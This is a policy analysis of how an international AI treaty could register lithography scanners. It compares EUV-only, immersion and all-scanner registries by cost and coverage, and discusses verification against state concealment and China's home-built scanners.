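# Designing a global registry of lithography tools for an AI treaty

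## Why a treaty would count lithography machines

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. Every advanced chip passes through scanners dozens of times during manufacture, and the chips that train and run large AI models need the most capable scanners on the market, which very few companies can build. Researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty have therefore considered whether a treaty could track chipmaking machines. No global registry of scanners exists. Under one, each state would declare the scanners on its territory, and an international body would keep the list and send inspectors to check it.

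### How a scanner prints a chip

A chipmaker builds chips on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The chips are made in layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. For each patterned layer, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it. A lithography scanner holds a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at several times its final size. A narrow slit of light sweeps across the mask while the wafer moves in step, and the optics shrink the image onto the resist. One sweep prints a field of at most 26 by 33 mm. The wafer then shifts and the scanner prints the next field, until the pattern covers the disc. Other machines develop the resist and etch the pattern into the material beneath or deposit new material, and the wafer comes back for its next layer. Each layer has to line up with the one below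 to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), an accuracy engineers call overlay.

How fine a line a scanner can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light and on how wide a cone of light its optics can focus. Dry DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners use light of 248 or 193 nm and have only air between lens and wafer. The best print lines roughly 60 nm wide. Immersion scanners also use 193 nm light but keep a film of water under the lens, which lets it focus light from steeper angles and print lines of about 38 nm. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners produce light of 13.5 nm by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and print lines of about 13 nm in one exposure. Air and glass absorb this light, so EUV scanners work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors.

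Chipmakers mix these machines. Even on the most advanced chips they use EUV for the densest layers and DUV for the rest. They can also push an immersion scanner past its own limit by multi-patterning, which means printing one dense layer through several exposures or extra deposition and etch steps. It is slow, and every added step is another chance of error, but it works: Chinese chipmakers, whom export controls bar from buying EUV machines, have made chips of the 7 nm node this way. (A node is the trade name of a process generation. Nothing on a 7 nm chip need measure 7 nm.)

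AI chips depend on the finest printing because they do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Their speed depends on how many transistors fit on the silicon and how little electricity each uses, and smaller transistors help with both. Designers already make some AI chips almost as large as the scanner's field allows, so the main way left to add transistors to a single piece of silicon is to print them smaller. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most AI chips come from versions of the five-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. They estimate that only two or three plants support that process, and note that one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all EUV machines.

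### What a registry can establish

In arms control, a registry is a list of what a state declares it holds. The other parties have the right to compare the list with what they find. For scanners, the first full list would be the baseline declaration, and the state would then report changes to it.

Nuclear inspectors judge such a list by its correctness and its completeness. An inspector can check that an entry is correct by going to the stated hall of a plant, finding the scanner, and comparing the model and serial number on its plate with the entry. But if the state keeps another scanner in a warehouse and has left it off the list, the list is incomplete, and the inspector could confirm every entry without learning of that scanner.

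Inspectors with access to the listed sites can check that a registry's entries are correct. Confirming that the registry is complete requires other evidence, because it doesn't show where unlisted machines might be.

In a review of how well inspectors had detected violations of nuclear agreements, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no case of a state even attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the standard safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The same safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. The agency began investigating secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it worked with special powers from the UN Security Council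 after the Gulf War. The stronger system that followed gives inspectors much more access to suspect sites and has had no known major failure. This is some evidence that it works, although the record would not include a violation that was fully concealed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), keeps the same division. It separates checking declared uses of large-scale AI hardware from ruling out undeclared ones, such as work in a hidden data centre. Its methods for both include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which provide information that a state did not put on its own list.

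Scanners have an advantage over uranium because, as Baker notes, uranium sources and nuclear facilities are relatively scattered, while the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated. A second list therefore seems feasible for most scanners, since a manufacturer knows who bought each machine. If the seller's government declares deliveries and the buyer's government declares holdings, a machine that the buyer leaves out shows up as a mismatch. This would not help with a scanner that a state built for itself.

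### From declaring chips to declaring machines

Baker also sketched what states might declare under a hypothetical treaty. They would keep an international organisation informed of "cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them", including the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each. That wording covers etching and deposition tools as well as scanners. Baker describes the scheme to show that verification could work, and explicitly does not recommend it.

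The most useful part of the sketch is its account of how a state might cheat. A state could declare its machines honestly but under-report what they produce. Inspectors could respond by putting instruments on the machines or their power supply and by checking the plant's purchases of materials. A state could also slip undeclared machines into a declared chip plant, or fab. To detect this, Baker suggests searching the plant, verifying its floor plan to find secret rooms, and continuously monitoring what passes through the gates. If a state built an entire secret fab, the other parties would have to rely on satellites and other intelligence, equipment suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to a suspect site. Baker adds that a state might divert machines from the facility that is supposed to destroy them.

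In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors at a chip plant may be able to use its floor area or its number of lithography machines to bound how many chips it could make. They add that the presence of EUV machines would show what kind of chips the plant can produce.

They don't work the bound out, but the arithmetic is short. If a plant has *N* scanners of one kind, each exposes *r* wafers an hour for *h* hours a year, and a finished wafer needs *k* exposures on that kind of scanner, then

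wafers per year ≤ *N* × *r* × *h* ÷ *k*.

Using round figures only for illustration, one EUV scanner that exposes 120 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year can process at most 60,000 wafers a year if each wafer needs 14 EUV exposures. With 60 large chips on each wafer, that makes 3.6 million chips before the plant throws out the defective ones.

The ceiling covers every kind of chip the plant prints, including phone processors, so the count of scanners can't by itself show how many AI chips the plant made. A single machine missing from the count could also make the ceiling too low by millions of chips. Wasil and colleagues list concealed manufacturing capability as the way to evade these inspections.

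Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking AI chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres. The same narrow supply chain makes it possible to track critical components such as EUV scanners, and they think this would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. They say this depends on how much the parties monitor and on whether another way of producing chips becomes viable.

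The fullest treaty text is by Scher and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published it in November 2025. The text describes a coalition led by the United States and China, with an Executive Council to govern it and a technical body to run verification.

Article V sets up a register for AI chips. It applies to any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must gather these chips into declared facilities and submit a register listing their location, type, quantity, serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. A state that plans to move chips, even within its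 own borders, must give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state can move the chips first and give notice as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body has coordinated the certification of their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission.

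Under Article VI, the technical body coordinates monitoring of AI chip plants and key inputs, and any plant it cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Chip sales between member states are presumed approved, but each transfer of AI chipmaking equipment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which weighs the risk that the receiving state will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that the rules differ because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a state that joined, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep producing chips for many more years.

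The draft controls equipment more strictly than chips, but Articles V and VI set up a register for chips and none for scanners. The accompanying notes list EUV machines among the inputs that might be a good start for monitoring, but don't specify what a state would declare about them. Under a transfer rule, the Council learns about a scanner when someone wants to move it, but many of the scanners that matter are already in fabs and may never move. Without a baseline declaration, the Council would approve additions without knowing the existing total.

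The draft also leaves trade between members in equipment for non-AI advanced chips unrestricted. But the same scanner can print phone processors one day and AI chips the next. The annexes meant to define the equipment would have to classify scanners as one or the other, and if scanners were classified as non-AI equipment, the strictest rule in Article VI would not cover the most important machine.

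Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. By November 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. They were also starting a dialogue in which Washington expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the US Treasury Secretary, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But AI chips and export controls remained in dispute (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

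### Machines, chips or fabs

The case for counting scanners begins with the claim that an AI treaty should control hardware. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and chips, but only the chips sit in a particular place where an inspector can count them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that verifiable controls are therefore easier to place on computing hardware than on the other inputs. This argument looks sound, though it may weaken with time. The report makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of hardware can do, in which case any limit on hardware would need regular tightening.

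The case also depends on nobody being able to make good AI chips without advanced scanners. This is true for large volumes of the best chips, but less true if "advanced" means EUV only. Multi-patterning on immersion scanners is a slower and more expensive alternative, which a registry of EUV machines alone would leave open. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

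A scanner can't make chips on its own, which is a common objection to counting scanners. The plant also needs machines to coat, etch, deposit and inspect, as well as masks and chemicals, and an AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The number of scanners therefore gives only a ceiling on output, and actual output may be far lower. The objection also raises the question of why a treaty should single out lithography, since two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and Scher and colleagues put memory production first in their list of things to monitor. Scanners are a good thing to count, but the sources don't establish that they are the only good one.

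The best argument for counting scanners rather than chips is that there are far fewer of them. Scher and Thiergart write that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. A lost or stolen chip is hard to find because from a distance it looks like any other computer part. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, that one with 1,000 might or might not be, and that one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus and needs the maker's engineers to install it. Only hundreds exist worldwide, so a fairly small inspectorate could visit every one.

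But a scanner registry covers only future chips. A state that declared every scanner could still train a forbidden model on chips it bought years earlier. A treaty that limits AI training would therefore need the chip register too, and the scanner registry would be there to keep new chips from going unrecorded. It would also help enforce any yearly cap on AI chip production that the Executive Council sets under Article VI, because anyone checking a cap needs to know roughly how many chips the plants could make.

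Counting lithography machines would give inspectors more information than counting fabs, because a fab's capacity depends on the equipment inside it. Fabs are fewer, and large ones are hard to conceal, but an owner can raise output by adding scanners to an existing hall without any change that a satellite would detect. A list of fabs would still be accurate, but it would not show the increase. Inspectors will want the fabs on record anyway, since a scanner's entry has to give its location.

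Declarations will not reveal a hidden scanner, but a scanner cannot make chips on its own, which helps inspectors. To use a hidden scanner, a state must also hide a clean room, the other machines, a large supply of electricity, a stream of masks and chemicals, and the staff to run it all. Inspectors can look for evidence of each of these in suppliers' records, satellite images and whistleblowers' reports. A scanner stored in a crate leaves very little evidence of this kind, so a state that planned to break the treaty later could keep one in storage until it needed it.

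## Which classes of tool to include

A treaty has to define its covered tools, the machines that a state must declare. For each class they might add to the definition, drafters need to ask how many AI chips a state could make on undeclared machines if the class were left out, and how many more entries, sites and owners inspectors would have to deal with if it were included.

"DUV" is too loose a word for the definition. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* contrasts Nikon's first DUV machine, which printed features of 500 nm in 1988, with an ASML model of 2022 that can pattern the finest features of advanced chips. Companies also stretch the word. The 279 DUV systems in ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025 include 54 that use 365 nm light from mercury lamps, which is longer than what engineers normally mean by deep ultraviolet. A treaty would do better to name the wavelength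 and say whether there is water under the lens. (That still leaves out nanoimprint and electron-beam tools, which print without projecting light and need a rule of their own.)

Sales totals need similar care because they can include other kinds of tools and used machines. ASML's annual report (ASML, 2025) counts 535 systems sold in 2025, but 208 of them measure or inspect wafers. Of the 327 lithography machines, 27 were used, according to the company's results release (ASML, 2026), so only 300 were new. A registry that correctly added those 300 would appear to be missing 235 machines if checked against the headline figure.

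The table shows ASML's sales by class, including used machines. Each average price is ASML's revenue from that class divided by the number of units sold.

| Class | Main makers | ASML 2023 | ASML 2024 | ASML 2025 | Average price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, high numerical aperture | ASML | 0 | 2 | 4 | €289 million |
| EUV, standard | ASML | 53 | 42 | 44 | €237 million |
| 193 nm immersion | ASML, Nikon | 125 | 129 | 131 | €79 million |
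| 193 nm dry | ASML, Nikon | 32 | 28 | 16 | €27 million |
| 248 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon | 184 | 152 | 78 | €13 million |
| 365 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon | 55 | 65 | 54 | €6 million |

### EUV and immersion scanners

EUV machines are an easy class to include. ASML sold 145 in the three years to 2025, to a small group of chipmakers and research centres, and each one matters a great deal. The earlier example assumed a scanner that exposes 120 wafers an hour, which gave a ceiling of 60,000 wafers a year. ASML's *Strategic report* puts its current standard model at 220 an hour, which raises the ceiling to 110,000.

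High-numerical-aperture machines focus a wider cone of EUV light and so print finer lines. ASML counted four as sold in 2025, all to customers' research facilities, and expects the type to start supporting mass production in 2027. Leaving them out would save the registry only a handful of entries and create a gap in its coverage within a year or so.

Immersion scanners are a harder case because they print many chips besides AI chips. ASML and Nikon both offer them, but ASML has nearly the whole market. Nikon sold three dry 193 nm machines and no immersion scanners in its 2026 fiscal year, according to *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026). Nikon is still pursuing sales, however, and in May 2026 it reported specific requests from several major chipmakers, mainly about its current immersion model, which it sells for the most critical layers (Nikon, 2026). Chinese firms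 are entering the market too, with a reported target of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (TrendForce, 2026). The definition should therefore describe the machine rather than name a manufacturer.

One undeclared immersion scanner could print the critical layers of 40,000 to 80,000 wafers of 7 nm chips a year, if other scanners print the remaining layers. Most of the numbers behind this estimate come from *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), in which Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue for tighter export controls on China. They write that the model Chinese chipmakers mostly buy exposes at least 275 wafers an hour, and that a 7 nm chip has about a dozen critical layers, each of which needs two to four exposures on such a machine. The critical layers therefore take 24 to 48 exposures per wafer, and a scanner running 7,000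 hours a year makes about 1.9 million exposures.

If each wafer holds 60 large chips and only one in five works, one machine could make at most roughly half a million to a million AI chips a year, and actual output would be much lower. (One in five is the lowest yield that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for the 5 nm process of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, so the yield at 7 nm is probably higher.) According to the same paper, China's whole fleet of several hundred machines has enough capacity for the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026, though that fleet also prints memory and phone chips. Even so, this class belongs on the list, because a single missing machine might still produce a significant number of AI chips.

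The whole class of immersion scanners belongs in the registry, including the less advanced models. When the Netherlands began licensing immersion scanners in 2023, it at first covered only the more advanced ones. That left out the NXT:1980i family, which can still make 7 nm chips and by one estimate accounts for 270 of the immersion scanners in Chinese fabs.

### Dry scanners

Dry 193 nm scanners come next. ASML sold only 16 in 2025, and Nikon sold only three in its last fiscal year. Squaring the ratios of the line widths given earlier shows that, in one exposure, an immersion scanner fits about 2.5 times as many features into the same area as a dry scanner, and an EUV scanner fits about 21 times as many. A state could make AI chips with dry scanners, but the chips would be large and slow and would use a lot of electricity. ASML builds dry and immersion machines on the same NXT platform,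 so inspectors would have to check that a scanner declared as dry was not an immersion model.

The 248 nm and 365 nm machines print still coarser patterns, and there are many of them. Nikon (2026) puts the world market for semiconductor lithography systems at 570 in 2025, and its own sales at 22 new and five refurbished machines in the year to March 2026. Subtracting these and ASML's 327 leaves about 216, most of them presumably made by Canon, whose scanners use 248 and 365 nm light. This figure is rough because the companies' reporting years differ and Nikon may count the market differently from ASML.

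ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 line from the early 1990s. It says factories make around two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones on PAS 5500 machines. An average 365 nm scanner costs less than €6 million, so the owners include universities and makers of sensors and power chips. A treaty that covered these older classes would add thousands of entries to the registry, and hundreds of owners who have no part in AI, but would block very little AI-chip production.

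### Masks and resist

Lithography also requires mask writers, which use electron beams to draw each layer's pattern onto a mask. IMS Nanofabrication of Austria and NuFlare of Japan make the leading models. Mask writers are few and hard to replace, which is a reason to include them, but counting them puts no useful ceiling on chip output because one set of masks can print a very large number of wafers. A state could also write masks at a declared site and carry them to a hidden fab in a small case. Counting mask writers would be a better way to estimate how many new chip designs a country can prepare.

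Mask inspection tools, from KLA of the United States and Lasertec of Japan, have even less effect on production volume. A chipmaker without them would print more defective chips, but it could catch some mask defects by examining test wafers.

Coater-developers spread the photoresist on the wafer and develop it after exposure. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes most of them. In a production line the coater-developer usually stands directly beside the scanner, and a robot passes wafers between the two, so a separate register would roughly duplicate the scanner list. Recording the coater-developer in the scanner's entry would be more useful. An inspector who found a coater-developer for 300 mm wafers next to an empty space would have an obvious reason to ask what stood there. The estimates below leave out all three of these classes, and drafters who wanted to register any of them would first need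 unit counts from the makers.

### What each design would cost

The registry could cover only EUV scanners, both EUV and immersion scanners, or all scanners. None of these options comes from a treaty draft. Manufacturers publish sales by class more readily than the number of machines in use, so the size of each registry has to be estimated.

The estimate for EUV is 350 machines, since ASML sold 145 in three years and sold far fewer a year when it introduced its current standard platform in 2013. The estimate for immersion is 1,600, which combines the 385 machines ASML sold from 2023 to 2025 with an assumed 80 a year for the 15 years before. It excludes Nikon's older machines, so it may be low. The estimate for all scanners is 12,000, assuming that makers sold 450 a year for 30 years and that nine in ten still exist. Any of these estimates could be wrong by a third, and the one for all scanners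 by more.

The number of sites is also an assumption. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, and adding memory plants and research centres gives perhaps 25 sites with EUV. The table uses assumed totals of 100 sites with EUV or immersion and 800 with any scanner. Yearly changes are one year's sales plus 5% of the fleet, to allow for machines that move, change hands or shut down.

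The inspection estimate assumes one routine visit to each site a year. It allows ten inspector-days per visit, for instance four people for two and a half days, to get through security, compare the halls with the floor plan and write the report. It adds a quarter of an inspector-day for each machine checked and one day of follow-up for each reported change.

| | EUV only | EUV and immersion | All scanners |
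|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the first list | 350 | 1,950 | 12,000 |
| Sites | 25 | 100 | 800 |
| Changes per year | 65 | 280 | 1,200 |
| Inspector-days per year | 400 | 1,800 | 12,000 |
| Inspectors, at 100 field days each | 4 | 18 | 120 |

These figures leave out analysts, interpreters and the search for undeclared sites, which could easily cost more than the routine visits. The ratios between the columns are more reliable than the numbers themselves. Most of the cost comes from the number of sites, and adding old scanners brings in hundreds of fabs that have nothing else to declare. Inspectors could visit every EUV and immersion site more than six times a year for the price of visiting every fab in the world once.

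### Two states to test the designs on

China is the obvious example of a state with immersion scanners but no EUV. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. The article finds the total plausible but doubts some of the other figures, and notes that no outsider knows how many of the advanced machines still run.

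Under an EUV-only registry, China would truthfully declare no tools and could go on expanding its production of 7 nm AI chips. If the registry also covered immersion tools, China would have to declare at least several hundred machines. The total would probably exceed the estimated 343, because that estimate leaves out multinational companies' fabs in China, and a state would have to declare every covered machine on its territory.

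Registering immersion scanners would also help track growth in China's most advanced chip production. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* argues that China can expand this production only with imported immersion scanners until its own are good enough. Each import would appear as a new entry for China and as a delivery in the exporter's records.

Public information is a poor substitute for those delivery records. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft believes that Chinese firms bought about 90 scanners of the NXT:1980i family in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can reconstruct these numbers from ASML's accounts, which report units by class worldwide and give China's share only as a percentage of sales. Used scanners of this family are also easy to buy. To check China's list, the treaty body would need machine-by-machine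 records from ASML and dealers.

Extending the registry to all scanners would add thousands of entries for machines in China but do little to tighten the limit on AI chips, because the scarce machines there are immersion scanners.

A state whose fabs are all old and make car electronics and sensors on dry scanners would declare nothing under either of the narrower designs. Inspectors would still have to confirm that it had nothing to declare, but they could do most of that with exporters' records and an occasional visit. If the state later bought an immersion scanner, inspectors would notice it immediately because it would be the state's first entry. If the registry covered every scanner, the same purchase would be harder to notice in a long inventory, and the state would have spent years reporting machines that nobody was worried about. Many states would be in this position, and some might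 refuse to join a treaty that required this reporting.

### How far to go

The best argument for listing only EUV tools is that the list could be almost perfect. One company made every machine and its engineers service them, so inspectors could check the whole list against one set of records. The list would also cover most of the chipmaking capacity that matters today. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China's capacity, nearly all of it without EUV, is 1 to 2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. An AI treaty could start with a few hundred entries and add other classes once inspectors had some experience.

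But that percentage applies only without a treaty. If the parties capped AI-chip production and counted only EUV machines, immersion would become the only way to make good AI chips with unregistered machines, and any state that wanted more than its share would have a reason to pay the higher cost. The United States and China also seem unlikely to agree to an EUV-only registry, since the US side would have to open its most valuable plants to inspectors while China would have no EUV machines to inspect. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, treats all immersion scanners as one class in its proposed ban on sales to China, so legislators are at least familiar with that boundary.

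The case for listing every scanner is that a hidden AI-chip fab would want a good number of older scanners as well as advanced ones. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip, of which only about a dozen are critical. ASML says its DUV machines, among which it includes its 365 nm ones, make most of the layers in microchips. A registry that tracked older scanners might therefore reveal the fab when a batch of 248 nm machines went somewhere unexpected.

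This advantage is real but smaller than it first appears. A plant's output is limited by whichever type of machine it has too few of, and older scanners are easy to find. If a state couldn't get them without attracting attention, it could print the coarse layers on its immersion scanners, though this would waste expensive machine time. Printing the fine layers on older scanners is much harder. And with 12,000 scanners on the list and more than a thousand changes a year, most unexpected shipments would turn out to be routine replacements, such as a new machine for a sensor factory whose old one dates from the 1990s.

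The treaty could cover only EUV and immersion scanners, and require any site that has one to report how many scanners of the other classes are in the same fab. This would provide much of the benefit of registering every class at lower cost, because it would add no sites or owners to the registry. Inspectors could compare the count with the floor plan, and a plant with far more immersion scanners than its declared products need would look odd. The count wouldn't help inspectors find a fab that the state had hidden entirely, but they would already be looking for that fab's immersion scanners.

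### Memory and packaging

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to the processor. Fedasiuk and Torres name the processor, memory and packaging as the three bottlenecks in China's AI-chip production, but this doesn't mean a lithography registry needs special rules for memory or packaging.

Memory plants already use the same scanners as processor plants. ASML attributes 171 of the 535 systems it sold in 2025 to memory, and its chief executive told analysts in July 2026 that DRAM makers were replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). If the treaty defines covered tools by type of machine, it will automatically cover those in DRAM plants. Memory companies might ask for an exemption because they don't make processors,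 but granting one would be dangerous because a scanner from a DRAM plant can print processor layers once someone moves it to a plant with the right supporting equipment. An exemption would also give up a limit on memory production that the parties may want for its own sake.

Some of the growth in lithography for memory chips will still fall outside the list. Canon (2026) reported a sharp rise in customers' willingness to invest in such lithography in the first quarter of the year, and Canon sells neither EUV nor immersion scanners. Canon's machines print the coarser layers of memory chips, so the same reasoning applies to them as to the older scanners in a processor plant.

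Packaging plants use much coarser lithography than chip fabs to print the wiring that joins processor and memory. Nikon gives the line widths for this work in micrometres, whereas the dense layers of a chip require widths measured in nanometres. In 2025 ASML shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging, the XT:260, which uses 365 nm light and exposes a larger area at once. Nikon has taken its first order for a digital system, the DSP-100. ASML also offers the XT:260 for image sensors, displays and photonics, so a registry of such machines would cover many plants that never handle AI chips. If AI-chip production proves easiest to limit at the packaging step, the parties could instead require states to declare their packaging plants and the number of AI processors that pass through them.

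## Home-built scanners and tools that do not use light

The treaty body can check an imported scanner against the seller's records, but if one Chinese company builds a scanner and another installs it, no foreign seller has a record of the machine. The documents about it belong to companies under the authority of the state whose declaration the inspectors want to check. Exports are unlikely to create foreign records. UBS analysts quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术* doubt that anyone outside China will use Chinese scanners, because the machines will probably fall short on yield and throughput and because of regulatory restrictions.

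News reports about Chinese scanners are hard to compare because they use the same words for different stages. Here, a prototype is a machine that produces light or test patterns in its maker's workshop. A tool in trial is installed in a chipmaker's plant, where engineers run test wafers through it. A tool is in volume production when the chipmaker uses it every day to print wafers for sale. "Mass production" in a headline may mean only that a company has started building several copies of a machine.

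### What China can build

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, says it has reached volume production, but only with dry scanners. In November 2026 it showed a model of a platform for 365 nm and 248 nm light at a trade fair in Shanghai. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports SMEE's claim that leading Chinese chipmakers run several of these machines and have processed more than 10 million wafers on them. SMEE also claims to source over 90% of the key components in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

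Exposing ten million wafers doesn't require a large fleet. If SMEE counts every pass through a machine, one scanner exposing 100 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year would reach that total in about 14 years, and 14 scanners would reach it in about a year. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project forecast of June 2026, which found that SMEE had sold mostly to packaging plants and had failed to break into the more demanding stages of chipmaking. In any case, a treaty limited to EUV and immersion scanners would not cover these machines. SMEE has a poor record with finer tools. It built a dry 193 nm prototype in 2011 but never achieved steady sales.

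The immersion tool is at the trial stage. Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology, a start-up linked to Huawei, built it, and SMIC began testing it in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool* compares it to an ASML model from 2008. The article does not establish whether SMIC was running the tool in its production flow or had only got light onto a wafer.

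In July 2026 a single unnamed source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, was leading production of immersion scanners with teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, which carried the Reuters report. The report said that deliveries were planned for later in the year and that the machine needed more testing. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published at almost the same time, said the first five machines had already been delivered. A registry would have to record how many of these scanners were in China's fabs, and outsiders can't tell from these reports whether the number that summer was five or zero.

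Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but had not yet produced a working chip. Former ASML engineers built it partly from salvaged ASML components, and recruits worked under false names, according to the report, which Daily Sabah published as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). In October 2026 Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source performs far below what a commercial scanner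 needs.

### How soon home-built scanners will matter

UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners within two to five years and thinks EUV unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project forecasts 2032 to 2038 for immersion scanners and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. People close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but that 2030 is more realistic.

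These dates refer to different milestones, so they conflict less than they seem to. UBS forecasts when China will be able to build immersion scanners in quantity. AI Futures Project forecasts when chipmakers will use Chinese scanners on a large commercial scale, to make 7 nm chips with immersion and 5 nm chips with EUV. It adds the time the established industry took to a Chinese starting date. For example, 30 years passed between Nikon's first DUV tool in 1988 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, and SMEE started in 2002, which gives 2032. This method is based on essentially one success, ASML. Chinese engineers can also skip the dead ends that ASML explored, though they lack suppliers as good as ASML's. UBS relies partly on patent activity, which is weak evidence that a machine will run reliably all day.

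The date that matters for a treaty may be earlier than any of the commercial ones. A chipmaker that has to compete won't use a slow scanner if it can buy a fast one, but a state trying to exceed a cap on AI chips might. Suppose a home-built immersion scanner exposes only 50 wafers an hour. With the same running hours, exposures per wafer and yield as in the earlier estimate for an ASML machine, it could print the critical layers of 7,000 to 15,000 wafers of 7 nm chips a year, enough for roughly 90,000 to 175,000 working AI chips.

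This assumes that the scanner's overlay is good enough for multi-patterning, which is doubtful. Tom's Hardware expects that SMIC will need a significantly redesigned machine for this and doesn't expect Chinese scanners to make chips below 10 nm before 2030. But a treaty signed now would still be in force then, so it needs a rule for home-built machines from the start.

### When a machine becomes an entry

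An imported scanner can be registered when it arrives, but a home-built one is put together over months in a workshop, so the treaty must define the point at which it has to be registered. The table compares four possible triggers.

| Trigger | What an inspector could check | What a builder could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Completed frame | A large structure on a vibration-damping base | Finished modules that no one has mounted on a frame |
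| Installed optics | The lens or mirrors in place, which show the class of scanner | A machine that is complete except for optics kept in a crate |
| First light | Light reaching the wafer stage | Any number of finished machines that no one has switched on |
| First exposed wafer | A patterned wafer, if the builder keeps one | A stock of working machines that have never printed |

The frame is the earliest point at which a state could be required to declare a scanner, but it is also the least informative, since a frame could end up in a dry scanner that the treaty doesn't cover. Requiring declaration at the first exposed wafer would be the easiest rule to evade, because the builder controls the wafer and can destroy it in seconds. That rule would also let a state assemble and test fifty scanners while truthfully declaring none. First light has a similar weakness, and the term is ambiguous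 because it could refer to a bench test of the light source before it is connected to anything.

Installed optics is the best of the four because the optics largely determine what a scanner can print and are among the hardest parts to make. The two people who described the Shenzhen prototype to Reuters said it lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team had struggled to obtain optics like those from Carl Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML.

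To solve the crate problem, the registry could list a machine when its builder installs the projection optics or when a frame and matching optics are at the same site, whichever happens first. Under this rule, the Shenzhen prototype would have been listed by early 2025. If machines were listed only after exposing their first wafer, outsiders could not tell whether the prototype belonged on the registry today.

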